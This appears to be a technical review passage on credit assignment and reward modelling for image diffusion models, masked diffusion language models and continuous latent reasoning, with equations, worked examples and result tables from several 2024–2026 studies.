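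Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, dealt with the unreliable labels differently. Their critic, DiNa-LRM, treats a human choice as weaker evidence when the latents are noisier. If the critic gives the preferred latent a score r⁺ and the other r⁻, it predicts that preference with probability

P = Φ((r⁺ − r⁻) / √(2 · σ_u²(t))), where σ_u²(t) = 2t² + 0.01

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a gap of zero between the scores gives a probability of 50%. On clean images, a gap of 0.2 gives a probability of about 92%. At t = 0.8, the same gap gives only 55%. The critic can thus learn from noisy pairs without having to assign them probabilities near 0% or 100%.

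The change raised average agreement with human preferences on four test collections from 70.7% to 71.5%. When the critic combined evidence from three noise levels, the gain was larger, from 70.4% to 72.5%. Liu's team built DiNa-LRM mainly to score finished images, and it adds some noise to them before scoring. It was most accurate at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7, and less accurate at 0.8.

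All these critics get their ability to interpret noisy images from a generator. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training two identical networks as critics, one starting from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the other from random weights. On HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences, the pretrained critic agreed with people 71.9% of the time after one pass through the training data, while the randomly initialized one reached only 63.0% after three. A version of the pretrained critic for larger images reached 74.0% on clean images, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750. Its accuracy fell at high noise but was still much better than guessing at the noise level where SPO had stopped.

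### How Latent Reward Registers work

The methods above fine-tune the borrowed network, at least in their standard versions. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adds a small reader beside it. Its main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a transformer that represents the noisy latent and the prompt as sequences of vectors called tokens. Each layer uses attention to pass information between tokens.

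The reader consists of 32 extra vectors, the registers, which start from the same learned values for every image. In each of the first 12 layers, they gather information from the image tokens, the text tokens and one another:

Q_{ℓ+1} = Q_ℓ + g_ℓ · Attention(Q_ℓ → [Q_ℓ, image_ℓ, text_ℓ]) · W_ℓ

Q_ℓ stands for the registers at layer ℓ, and g_ℓ and W_ℓ come from the generator's frozen weights. The only new part of this step is a learned matrix, shared by all 12 layers, that determines what the registers attend to. The image and text tokens never attend to the registers, so adding the registers does not change the generator's computation. Information gathered in the registers carries over from each layer to the next.

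After the twelfth layer, a small module combines the registers with summaries of the generator's features from layers 4, 8 and 12. A small output network, or head, then turns each of the 32 results into a number, and the score is the average of these numbers. Feng's team trained two heads, one to imitate HPSv3 and the other to imitate ImageReward, both of which score finished images. Without the registers, average agreement with human preferences fell from 68.3% to 64.3%.

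The researchers trained the heads on about 30,000 prompts with four images each. They added the same noise to two images for the same prompt. Using DiNa-LRM's allowance for uncertainty, they then taught each head to rank the noisy versions as its scorer ranked the clean ones. The heads therefore learned human preferences only indirectly, through automatic scorers.

The registers' scores can suggest which of two equally noisy latents is more promising, but they do not estimate the expected reward of either. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores at the same noise level, so adding 5 to every score at t = 0.8 would leave the loss unchanged. Nothing in the training makes scores from different steps comparable, either.

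### A test at 80% noise

Feng's team tested the critics on 54,170 pairs of finished images from four collections of human judgements. They mixed every image with noise at t = 0.8 and counted how often each critic gave the higher score to the image people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. For reference, HPSv3 scored the clean images.

| Critic | Input | ImageReward pairs | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
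|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Clean image | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Latent Reward Registers | 80% noise | 63.1% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| DiNa-LRM | 80% noise | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| LRM-SDXL | 80% noise | 58.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 58.0% |

HPSv3 scored about 25 percentage points above chance, and the registers scored 18 points above, almost three-quarters as much. The registers' 68.3% comes from adding the scores of the two heads, and the better head alone reached 67.9%. The registers' lead over DiNa-LRM is small, and DiNa-LRM did better on HPDv2. LRM-SDXL is a version of LRM built on an older generator, which may partly explain its lower score.

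The table leaves out StitchVM, a strong competitor. Go and colleagues built this critic by joining the early layers of a frozen generator to the later layers of an existing scorer. They looked for a pair of layers where a linear map could turn the generator's features into the scorer's, then briefly trained the connection and the scorer's remaining layers. For smaller scorers, this took about ten GPU-hours and needed no human labels. With HPSv3 as the scorer, StitchVM matched human preferences on 84.5% of HPDv2 pairs at a noise level of 0.5, 80.9% at 0.75 and 75.7% at 0.9. The registers' 78.1% at 0.8 lies between the last two figures, so the two critics may be about equally accurate.

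The test at 80% noise used finished images with noise added, not states from a sampler. Each latent therefore contained a faint trace of one particular picture, and the critic had to tell which trace people would prefer. During generation, there is no finished picture, and the latents carry whatever errors the generator has made so far, so they may not resemble noised images from a dataset. A method that picks among candidates from the same parent latent also has to judge much smaller differences than those between two unrelated pictures. The 68.3% result is good evidence that noisy latents contain usable information about quality, but weaker evidence about how often the registers would choose correctly during generation.

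### Using the scores

Using the critic during generation does test it on the sampler's own states. Feng's team turned the registers into a training signal by computing the gradient of their score, the small change to the latent that would raise the score fastest. For each latent that the generator being trained reached, they took the step that the original generator would have taken and added a push in that direction:

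target = original step + α · (size of that step) · (direction that raises the score)

The generator then learned to reproduce the target. The researchers compared this method with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models and gives every denoising step the same credit, based on the finished image.

| Generator | HPSv3 score before training | After Flow-GRPO | After training with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
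| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 8.55 | 10.26 | 11.57 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 9.89 | 12.06 | 12.38 |

The register method reached Flow-GRPO's scores with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU-hours. The quality gains show that the registers pass on HPSv3's preferences effectively, but they need some caution because HPSv3 was both the scorer the registers had learned to imitate and the main measure of success. ImageReward scores also rose, from 1.18 to 1.34 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 1.14 to 1.23 on FLUX, although the head used here had not learned to imitate ImageReward. Some rival methods over-optimised, raising the target score while visibly damaging the pictures.

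Other critics also save time more clearly than they raise the final score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium twice with the same critic. When the critic scored only finished images, the HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 10.07. When it compared candidates at every step, the score reached 10.28, and training converged about 3.5 times faster in GPU-hours. Go and colleagues used StitchVM in a training method called DiffusionNFT to stop generation early and score the unfinished latent. This reduced compute from 191.5 GPU-hours to 84.7, with almost identical results.

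The same scores can improve pictures without any training. Adding the registers' push during sampling raised the HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 8.55 to 10.70 and made generation 1.8 times slower. Equally large pushes in the direction that usually strengthens a picture's match to its prompt gave a score of 8.50, so the direction of the push mattered, not just its size. Guiding only the first 18 of 42 steps, where the noise level is above 0.8, kept about 80% of the improvement. This is the best evidence that the registers work on very noisy states from a real sampler, although the early pushes were also six times as strong as those in the middle of the process.

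A critic can also choose among partial images, much as best-of-N selection chooses among finished ones. Go and colleagues ran four images in parallel, used StitchVM to pick the best of several candidates for each image at certain steps, and regularly replaced weak images with copies of stronger ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this gave a GenEval score of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for choosing the best of four finished images. On the larger version, the scores were 0.70 and 0.68.

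### Why the direction is harder than the score

Guidance asks more of a critic than ranking does. To choose between two latents, a critic only has to put them in the right order. To push a latent, it must also know how the value changes in thousands of directions. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, shows what the right direction is:

∇V(x_t) = ((1 − t) / t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

Cov is the covariance between the finished latent and its reward, over all the finished latents that x_t could have come from. If pictures with the dog on the left tend to score higher, the gradient pushes x_t towards those pictures. Both common ways of estimating this direction get worse as the set of possible pictures grows, so they do worst early in sampling, when that set is largest.

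The one-step guess treats the reward as linear around the average image. This causes little error near the end, when the possible images are nearly identical, but can cause large errors when they differ. In the example with +1 and −1, every latent has the same value, so moving the latent brings no benefit. But the square of the average increases away from zero, so its gradient still pushes the latent outwards.

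A learned critic makes a different error. If it learned from a collection of images q and the generator produces images p, its error in the gradient is

((1 − t) / t²) · (Cov_q − Cov_p)[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

A latent with little noise almost determines the picture, so the difference between q and p hardly matters. At high noise, the latent contains little information about the picture, and the critic relies on what earned high scores in its training data. StitchVM was trained on dataset images with an empty prompt. If most were photographs and the user wants a watercolour, its early guidance may favour changes that would improve a photograph. Training the critic on the generator's own images would remove the mismatch, but each noisy latent could still lead to images with widely varying rewards, so the critic would need many examples to learn their average.

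Kim checked the theory on Stable Diffusion 3.5 by guiding one step at a time. Early steps, guided either by the one-step guess or by StitchVM, raised the score of a preference model called HPSv2 less than half as much as late steps did. VaLoP, the proposed remedy, takes a trial step to a less noisy latent, asks the critic for a direction there and translates it back to the current latent. If the trial step goes from noise level t to s, and g_s is the critic's gradient at s, the corrected direction is

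g_t = g_s − (t − s) · Jᵀ g_s

The matrix J describes how the generator's predicted velocity changes with the latent. A trial step of zero length gives ordinary critic guidance, and a step all the way to t = 0 gives the one-step guess. Intermediate steps worked best, with s at 60% to 80% of t.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, VaLoP raised the HPSv2 score to 0.382, from 0.286 without guidance and 0.366 with StitchVM alone. StitchVM alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.694 to 0.647, so its images scored higher on HPSv2 but followed the prompt less closely. VaLoP raised the GenEval score to 0.726. It took 30 seconds to generate each image instead of 18, but a version that learned to predict the correction took 15 seconds and reached an HPSv2 score of 0.387.

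Some robot policies produce movements by denoising, and their success can be measured without relying on a scorer's taste. VaLoP used a critic to guide SmolVLA, a small robot model, and raised its success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, from 61.4% to 66.3%. The best earlier guidance methods reached 65.7%, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

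## Can the final reward be divided among denoising steps?

A critic for noisy latents must be trained separately and is least reliable where the noise is heaviest. Developers can instead score only the finished image and divide that score among the denoising steps. The simplest rule gives every step the same credit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used this rule to bring GRPO to flow models. GRPO needs a probability for every step, but a standard flow sampler is deterministic. The researchers therefore added fresh noise ε at each step:

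next latent = μ_θ(x_t) + σ_t · √Δt · ε

Here μ_θ(x_t) is the average next latent the network predicts, σ_t is the strength of the added noise and Δt is the length of the step. A correction inside μ_θ keeps the distribution of latents at each noise level unchanged. If a finished image scores above its group's average, training moves μ_θ at every step towards where the noise pushed the latent, using the same advantage each time. If the image scores below average, training moves μ_θ away from it.

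Giving every denoising step equal credit for the final reward works. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and the accuracy of text in its images from 59% to 92%. Training used ten denoising steps per image, compared with 40 in normal use.

### What equal credit ignores

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, identify two faults in this rule. One is that it ignores the order in which a picture forms. Broad shapes have low spatial frequencies and fine details have high ones. At frequency k, the ratio of picture to noise in a latent is

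((1 − t) / t)² · 1 / |k|^α

The exponent α is positive because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. If α is 2, details sixteen times finer than a given shape are as visible at t = 0.2 as that shape was at t = 0.8. Early steps therefore determine the layout and late steps determine the texture. Equal credit gives the same reward to a step that places an object and a step that sharpens an edge.

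Equal credit also rewards mistakes that later steps repair. If an early step makes a car the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, the finished image may score well, and training then reinforces both steps.

Rewarding mistakes that later steps repair mainly adds noise to training, rather than teaching the model the wrong lesson. Suppose later steps repair the colour in 60% of images with the mistake, while 90% of images without it turn out well. The mistake then earns an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for avoiding it, so training still discourages it over many images. But it takes about 15 images of each kind for the two averages to differ by two standard errors. Better credit assignment could mainly help the model learn the same lesson from fewer images.

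### Rewarding each step's improvement

Savani's team estimated the reward after every step. They finished each latent with five quick deterministic steps and scored the resulting image. (A single jump would have given the average image that often misleads scorers.) *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) also scores a latent by finishing it deterministically. In Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method from Savani's team, each step earns the gain in estimated reward:

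g_t = r_{t−1} − r_t

Timesteps count down to zero, so r_{t−1} is the estimate after the step. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 for the starting noise and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after three steps. The gains are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to the total improvement of 0.7. The middle step receives a negative gain even though the final image scores well.

To turn these gains into advantages for GRPO, Savani's team subtracted the mean of all the gains in the group from each gain and divided by their standard deviation. Every image in a group starts from the same noise, so a second image would also start at 0.2. If its later estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the advantages are as follows.

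| Image and quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, gain | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Image B, gain | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Image A, advantage with equal credit | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Image B, advantage with equal credit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Image A, advantage with joint normalisation | +0.63 | −1.52 | +1.70 |
| Image B, advantage with joint normalisation | −0.45 | +0.09 | −0.45 |

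Normalising each step separately would compare a gain only with gains at the same step of other images. With two images, the results would always be +1 and −1, even if the gains differed by only 0.001. Early gains were usually the largest, and joint normalisation preserves this pattern. The model learned faster with joint normalisation, but both methods reached similar final rewards.

The gains add up to the right total, but each step's update uses only its own gain. That would be sound if r_t were the latent's exact value, which includes the expected benefit of later steps. (Reward shaping relies on the same difference in value.) But r_t is estimated from one rough completion. Image A's second step might have removed a badly placed object and left a gap for the third step to fill. If the five-step completion failed to fill that gap, the second step would be penalised for a useful change.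 Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step part of the credit for later gains, but this brought no significant improvement. They cite a theorem under which maximising each gain separately is nearly optimal, but it requires a form of diminishing returns that they did not verify for their rewards.

### Faster learning, but perhaps not better models

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed one-third to one-half as many training iterations as Flow-GRPO to reach a given reward. Each iteration took longer because every latent needed its own completion and score. Generation time rose from 13.7 to 24.4 seconds with PickScore as the reward, and from 7.9 to 29.8 seconds with ImageReward. Savani's team still reported that total training time fell by 20–40%, and the final reward was higher in three of four settings.

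The effect on GenEval was smaller. Training on PickScore raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.71 with stepwise credit and to 0.68 with equal credit. Without the usual guidance towards the prompt, both methods reached 0.60.

A longer run, trained directly on GenEval's reward for 400 GPU-hours, reached 0.87. Savani's team compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, citing the original Flow-GRPO paper. But Liu and colleagues reported 0.95 in that paper, so the 0.72 may come from partway through a longer run. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that stepwise credit leads to a better final model. Stepwise credit may make training more stable, though. Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 iterations on a text-rendering task, and again with a large vision-language model as the scorer. The stepwise version trained steadily on both.

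The number of quick steps seems to matter little. Savani and colleagues write that one to three steps give noisy rewards, but their runs with two, five and eight steps performed about equally well. Changing the sampler had a clearer effect. Flow-GRPO's added noise leaves visible grain in the images, which makes scorers trained on clean images less reliable. A cleaner way of adding randomness improved both methods, and stepwise credit still performed better.

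TempFlow-GRPO (2025) isolates a step's effect more directly. As Savani and colleagues describe it, the sampler runs deterministically up to one step, branches there by adding different noise, and finishes each branch deterministically. Any difference between the branches' final rewards must then come from the branching step. The method needs a lot of compute because the number of network passes grows with the square of the number of steps. It also relies on a hand-designed schedule that gives noisier steps more weight.

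### Does similarity to the final latent measure contribution?

Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, divide the final reward without scoring any intermediate image. They measure the cosine similarity between each latent and the finished one, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each step's share of the reward is its share of the total rise in similarity:

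step reward = final reward · (rise in similarity at this step / total rise)

If the similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8 and then 1.0, the increases are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a final reward of 0.9 is split into those same amounts. In practice, Liao's team averaged the similarities over windows of five steps to smooth out fluctuations.

The method gives less credit to steps that make some kinds of mistakes that are later repaired. If an early step makes a car red and the finished car is blue, that step moved the latent less far towards the final image, so it earns less credit. But similarity measures how much of the final image a step produced, whether or not that part improved the image. If a step adds a sixth finger to a hand and the final image keeps it, adding the finger still counts as movement towards the final image.

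Similarity can also barely change when a small detail that determines the reward is added. Suppose the background accounts for 99% of the final latent's squared length and the words on a sign for 1%. If the background is complete and the sign is still blank, the similarity is √0.99, or about 0.995. Adding the correct words raises it by only about 0.005, but may raise a text-accuracy reward from 0 to 1.

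Much of the rise in similarity simply comes from removing noise. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the noise and the finished latent have the same length, a flow model's mixture of the two has a similarity to the finished latent of about

(1 − t) / √((1 − t)² + t²)

This is 0.24 at t = 0.8 and 0.97 at t = 0.2 whether the picture is good or bad, so only departures from that curve can reveal anything about a particular image. Liao and colleagues did find that the pattern varied between prompts, but they also state that their measure is "not a causal or counterfactual attribution".

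CoCA still helped training. Liao's team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about 45 kinds of animal and tested it on eight others. With ImageReward as the target, the test score was 1.32 with CoCA, 1.01 with equal credit and 0.94 with a learned critic. CoCA also converged 25–100% faster than the earlier methods, measured by the number of images scored. With a stronger GRPO-based trainer and HPSv2 as the only reward, CoCA raised the score only from 37.13 to 37.20. It also beat three fixed schedules that favoured early steps. A stricter test would compare CoCA with a fixed schedule equal to its average curve, to show whether the differences in credit between images matter.

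One of the team's experiments seems to contradict the success of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. When they replaced similarity with the reward of the predicted clean image, the aesthetic score on the test animals fell from 7.41 to 6.56. They attribute the drop to scorers that cannot evaluate noisy predictions. Savani's team used several quick steps and a newer generator, which may explain why its result differed.

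Liao and colleagues argue that dividing the reward leaves the training objective unchanged because the shares add up to the original reward, but this guarantee doesn't hold as stated. Crediting every step with the full sum would give all steps equal credit again. Their formula instead credits each step with its own share and all later shares, which gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the example. Leaving out earlier shares preserves the objective only if later steps cannot affect those shares. Here they can, because every share depends on the final reward and the final latent. CoCA is better understood as a useful way of emphasising early steps.

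### Different rewards at different times

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as a match with the prompt, beauty and correct spelling. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, estimated when each reward becomes informative. They took images from a stronger generator, added noise and had their own model finish each noisy latent 16 times. For the setting they used in training, a reward's gain between two noise levels is

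gain = log(average reward from the less noisy latents) − log(average reward from the noisier ones)

If completions from one noise level have an average reward of 0.2 and those from the next average 0.4, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. Spelling and GenEval's object checks gained most in the noisy steps. HPSv2, PickScore and aesthetic scores gained more evenly across the steps.

ReCAST gives each reward more weight at the steps where its gain is larger, under two constraints: each reward keeps the total weight that the developer chose, and every step has the same total weight. Suppose there are two steps and two rewards, spelling and beauty, with equal total weight. After each reward's gains are scaled to average 1, the gains for spelling are 1.6 at the early step and 0.4 at the late step, and those for beauty are 0.8 and 1.2. ReCAST takes the exponential of each number, then rescales the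 results by reward and by step until both constraints hold. Spelling then has 69% of its weight on the early step, and beauty has 69% on the late step.

Chen's team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in two settings, each with four rewards, five ways of setting the budgets and three random seeds. With spelling among the rewards, ReCAST raised the average combined score from 2.867 to 2.920 and beat constant weights in 11 of 15 comparisons. When GenEval replaced spelling, the scores were nearly equal, at 2.878 and 2.881. On four scorers not used in training, ReCAST scored higher on average in both settings.

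ReCAST uses the same weights for every image, so it cannot identify a bad step in a particular image. It addresses the order in which images form, but not mistakes that are later repaired.

### Half-written text

Some language models also generate by denoising. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called mask tokens. At each step it predicts a token for every blank but keeps only the few predictions it is most confident about. Partway through the face-mask problem, the text might read "3 × __ = 6 masks __ day". People can read these fragments, unlike a noisy latent, but a fragment may not contain a complete claim to judge. The model can also fill in the blanks out of order, so the answer may appear before the working.

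In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to train LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, using an existing critic for written mathematics. They built on Diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion language models. The critic was designed for complete reasoning steps in order, with a marker after each one. The researchers inserted a marker every 16 denoising steps, but these intervals do not correspond to reasoning steps. The critic often failed to return a valid number. Replacing the failures with zeros added noise to the training signal, and on MATH the critic's score rose while accuracy fell.

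This is evidence against reusing a critic built for ordered text, not against critics for half-written text in general. The researchers note that another method, TraceRL, trains a value model for diffusion language models. They chose to work without one and derived a reward from completions:

R = share of correct completions from the half-written text − share of correct completions from the blank page

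GRPO already generates completions from the blank page, so only the half-written text requires extra work. Xie's team picks one random point in each attempt and completes the text from there. The reward then affects only attempts that beat their group's average:

total advantage = A + R if A is positive, and A otherwise

The advantage A is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of six attempts are right, A is +0.67 for the right ones and −0.33 for the wrong ones. If the half-written text from one right attempt leads to a correct answer five times in six, R is 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5 and the total is 1.17. If the other right attempt's half-written text does no better than the blank page, its total stays at 0.67. Wrong attempts stay at −0.33, even if their half-written text often leads to a correct answer.

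This condition makes correctness the main criterion, but it doesn't completely protect correct answers, since R can be negative. If five of six attempts are right, a correct one has an advantage of only 0.17, and a poor half-written state could push its total below zero. Even so, removing the condition lowered accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, from 52.0% to 41.4% at a length of 256 tokens. The main results at that length were as follows.

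| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 32.4% | 19.5% | – |
| Diffu-GRPO | 79.8% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 3.2 |
| Diffu-GRPO with the text critic | 80.9% | 36.0% | – | 7.6 |
| Diffu-GRPO with the denoising process reward | 82.2% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 3.4 |

A weak baseline may account for much of the large gain on Countdown. A later study trained the same model with Diffu-GRPO and reached 50.3% at this length without any process reward. The gains in mathematics were small and uneven, and at 128 and 512 tokens the process reward lowered MATH accuracy by about one point.

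The method also doesn't divide credit among steps. It adds the same number to every token in the attempt, and that number is highest when the half-written text makes the right answer likely. When the trained model filled all its remaining blanks at once halfway through generation, it solved 27.3% of Countdown problems, compared with 6.6% for Diffu-GRPO. GPT-5 also judged that a reader could more often reach the model's answer by following its working. But in several of the examples Xie and colleagues print, the working is little more than the correct expression, which the model then repeats as its answer.

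### Weighting tokens by the step that committed them

The later study with the stronger baseline gives tokens different amounts of credit. Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, use predictions that the model makes for blanks and normally throws away. After generation ends, they look up how probable the model had considered its eventual choices at each earlier step. If S is the average log-probability of those choices over the positions that remain blank after a step, the step's progress is

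δ = S after the step − S before the step

Suppose the model fills in a multiplication sign and S rises from −1.2 to −0.7, so δ is 0.5. The typical probability of the remaining tokens has risen from about 30% to 50%. The method compares δ with its values at the same step of the other attempts. If δ is 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, the tokens committed at that step get a weight of 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15. Advantages of +1 and −1 become +1.15 and −1.15 for those tokens. With six attempts per problem, the weights stay between 0.79 and 1.21.

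The score measures how much a step settled the rest of the text, using the model's own choices as the reference whether they were right or wrong. A step that makes the model confident in a wrong answer therefore scores as high as one that makes it confident in a right answer, and only the final reward distinguishes them. Computing the score adds at most 3.2% to training time.

Karimi Monsefi's team added these weights to three training methods: wd1, Diffu-GRPO and GDPO. The weights helped most on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where each number restricts the others. With wd1, the share of empty cells filled correctly at 256 tokens rose from 40.5% to 76.1%, but with Diffu-GRPO it rose only from 26.2% to 29.2%. Countdown accuracy rose from 50.3% to 55.2% with Diffu-GRPO but fell from 62.5% to 60.1% with GDPO at 128 tokens. Gains in mathematics averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The full DACA-GRPO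 method also uses a better estimate of each token's probability, which often contributed at least as much as the weights on mathematics and code. The Sudoku and Countdown results come from the weights alone.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried six intervals for recording the predictions and reported the best for each setting. On MATH-500 at 256 tokens, wd1 scored 36.7% without the weights and 39.8% with them at the best interval. The average over all six intervals was 38.6%, a gain of 1.9 points instead of 3.1.

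### Credit for a false step

The most careful of these scores estimate how much a step changed the expected result. CoCA and DACA-GRPO use looser substitutes: movement towards the final image and growing confidence in the final text. This loses little for images, because an image denoising step contains no claim that could be unjustified.

Half-written text contains claims, but the reward a step earns can be unrelated to whether its claims are true. This is easy to see when a model writes the answer before the working. Suppose a masked diffusion model works on the circle problem with five points, starts with a value of 0.6, and fills in the answer, 16, first. If nothing can now change the answer, the value rises to 1 and that step earns +0.4. The model might then write a sound derivation, or it might falsely claim that the number of regions doubles with each point. The answer stays correct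 and the value stays at 1 in both cases, so every line of the working earns zero.

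## Can written solutions supervise continuous thoughts?

Unlike half-written text, a continuous thought contains no words to grade. But many training problems come with written solutions, which a developer can use during training and drop afterwards.

Most of the experiments use GSM8K-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8K. It has about 385,000 training problems, which GPT-4 helped generate, and its solutions are usually bare expressions such as "6 × 7 = 42".

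### Replacing written steps one at a time

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained Coconut in stages. The model first learns to write full solutions. At stage k, the researchers delete the first k written steps and insert k × c continuous thoughts in their place, where c is the number of vectors per step. The model must then predict the remaining text:

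loss at stage k = − Σ_{j>k} log p(step j | question, thoughts for steps 1 to k, steps k+1 to j−1)

In the face-mask problem, a correct solution has the lines "3 × 2 = 6" and "6 × 2 = 12". At stage 1, vectors replace the first line and the model has to write the second, which is easier if the vectors contain the number 6. But the loss doesn't require them to contain it. Hao's team stresses that a thought only has to help predict what follows, not compress the deleted step. By the last stage, no written steps remain and the answer is the only target.

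GPT-2 solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems with six continuous thoughts, compared with 16.5% when trained to answer directly and 42.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Without the staged training, continuous thoughts gave only 14.4%. Part of the improvement did not depend on the vectors. The model reached 21.6% when the researchers deleted written steps on the same schedule and put nothing in their place. It reached 24.1% with pause tokens, which are fixed placeholders that allow extra computation but carry no result forward.

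The vectors mattered much less on ProsQA, a logic test in which the model must find a path through statements like "every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut scored 97.0% and the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%, but pause tokens gave 96.6% and deletion alone gave 95.5%. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result on a graph task, where a trained Coconut model scored 98.0% with its thoughts and 97.8% without them. Written solutions can evidently teach a model to solve such problems without making it depend on the vectors.

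### Matching a model that has read the solution

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages and trained one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns from the question and the written solution. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Both tasks include the words "The answer is:", and the researchers compare the model's hidden states at that colon:

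L_match = (1/M) · Σ_l |h_l(teacher) − h_l(student)|

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer l and M is the number of layers. This term changes only the student's states, and the full loss adds it to the ordinary prediction losses for both tasks. At the colon, the teacher's state already reflects the solution it has read, and the student must reach a similar state using only its continuous thoughts.

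The researchers removed the last written step from the teacher's solutions because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. GPT-2 scored 43.7% with that step removed and 31.7% with it left in, compared with 44.1% for a model that wrote its reasoning. Removing the matching term reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 24.5%. On Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning and 30.9% for direct answers.

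*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues from theory that effective training needs a curriculum, which is hard to reconcile with CODI's success without stages. But CODI supervises only the state that follows the thoughts and doesn't assign any thought to a particular step, so one thought vector could perform most of the computation.

### Making each thought reproduce its step

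Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's training could collapse as they added more thoughts, with accuracy dropping as low as 12.5% after the fifth. The vectors in the failed model had become nearly alike, and converting them to tokens gave mostly numbers and few operators.

Their remedy was an auxiliary decoder, a second language model that receives thought k and has to write out step k. It doesn't see the question or the other thoughts. If z_k is the thought and y_{k,t} is token t of the written step, the loss is

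L_step = − Σ_k Σ_t log p_decoder(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,<t})

L = λ_step · L_step + λ_answer · L_answer

The λ terms are weights, and L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the answer. Training adjusts the thoughts as well as the decoder, so the thoughts come to contain what the decoder needs. The developer discards the decoder after training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model.

Suppose the written step is "6 × 7 = 42" and the decoder gives its five tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The loss is about 1.13, of which the multiplication sign contributes 0.69. Training therefore strongly favors vectors that specify the operator, which the collapsed models had lost. It favors vectors that contain the result less strongly, because the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens during training and can compute 42 from "6 × 7 =" without the vector.

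Wei's team added this loss to both Coconut and CODI and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | – | – | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | – | – | 61.1% | 64.1% |

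Step-level supervision helped in every case, and it helped Coconut much more than CODI. But on the two larger models, continuous thoughts remained 8 to 9 points behind written reasoning. They did better on three other arithmetic datasets the models had not been trained on, where the 8B model averaged 65.2% with SIM-CoT and 62.6% with written reasoning.

### The same model with different supervision

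These methods differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which part of the supervision matters. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts using GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug. Every run started from a model that had already learned to write solutions.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, no reasoning | 18.7% |
| Continuous thoughts, answers only | 18.3% |
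| Answers plus reconstructing the steps, no curriculum | 18.2% |
| Coconut's curriculum | 31.2% |
| Curriculum plus matching step embeddings | 23.2% |
| Curriculum plus reconstructing the steps, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Curriculum plus reconstructing the steps, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

The curriculum made the largest difference. The model had to be trained on the remaining written steps as vectors were gradually added. A run that added vectors gradually but used only answers as targets stayed at 18.7%.

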